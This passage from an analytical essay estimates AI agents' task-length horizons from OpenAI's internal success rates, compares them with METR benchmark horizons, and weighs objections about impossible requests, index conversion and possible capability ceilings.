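OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. Between March and October, they rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting METR's formula to the midpoints of these two bands gives the following horizons.

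| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are close to Naam's and support his claim that the tasks AI can do very reliably have hardly become longer. But the 50% horizon in the same data doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents became much more likely to finish long tasks, while the length of task that researchers could safely leave to them barely changed. The 50% figures are more certain because they are closer to the lengths of the tasks OpenAI measured, whereas the 80% figures come from extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes.

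A shorter horizon on real work than on a benchmark does not imply a ceiling. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours on METR's tasks and 2.2 hours on OpenAI's, the gap is about 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings. At METR's current pace, real work would be about 15 months behind the benchmark. A difference in growth rates matters more in the long run. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about a thousandfold, one that doubles every 5 months grows about 150-fold, and one that doubles every 19 months grows less than fourfold.

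### Replies to Naam

Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. He needed it because METR's own horizons had become unreliable at the frontier, but converting index points into hours magnifies errors. A 14-point rise has gone with a roughly tenfold longer horizon. At that rate, a score five points too high makes a model's horizon 2.3 times too long. The score would have to be off by about 21 points, or a year and a half of progress, to explain a 33-fold gap, so the conversion could account for some of the gap but probably not all of it.

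Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. It hasn't released comparable data, so its internal horizons could be much longer than OpenAI's. Such a lead would affect the 133-fold and 177-fold figures, which compare the best model anywhere with the work of two companies, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold figures, for which Naam compared each company's work with that company's own models.

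The most interesting objection is that some of the tasks researchers give agents are impossible. Researchers ask for things that can't be done, or leave out information the agent would need, while METR tries to remove such tasks from its test. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. An agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. By METR's formula with β at 1, its 80% horizon would be only a quarter as long as it would be without the impossible requests, while its 50% horizon would be about 30% shorter. If 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon, however capable it was.

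Impossible requests could therefore explain a good part of the gap in level. A constant share of them would not explain slow growth, because it would shorten every horizon by the same factor. But the share might be rising, since people give harder and vaguer tasks to agents they have come to trust, and OpenAI's mix of tasks did change during the year. OpenAI could settle this by giving each new model the same sample of old requests.

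Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, and METR gives a similar warning. His evidence for a slowdown is weaker, because it covers a few months at one reliability level and the same company's results look quite different at another.

### Which ceilings remain possible

METR's record rules out a ceiling of a few hours on software tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. It rules out the 3.3-hour ceiling implied by the single logistic curve, and almost certainly the ceiling of about 13 hours implied by the two-part model. Even if the human times behind GPT-6 Astra's result are 2.3 times too long, its horizon is still about 17 hours.

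A ceiling not far above the present level would be much harder to see. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 hours, the percentage growth rate at 40 hours is 80% of its starting value, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would have lengthened only to 4.5. Changing the tasks alone has moved METR's estimates by about that much. With a ceiling of 80 hours, the doubling time would already be 7.2 months, and accurate measurements of a few models should be enough to detect that. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass 80 hours within four months of reaching 40, and 200 hours after about eight.

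The record rules out almost no pattern of growth in AI judgement. METR has only one round of results, in which models did worse than people, and one round is not enough to distinguish a low ceiling from an early stage of growth. The record is similarly inconclusive for dependable everyday work. The 80% horizon rose from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, which is compatible with slow exponential growth, a growing share of requests that models have no chance of completing, or a ceiling of half an hour.
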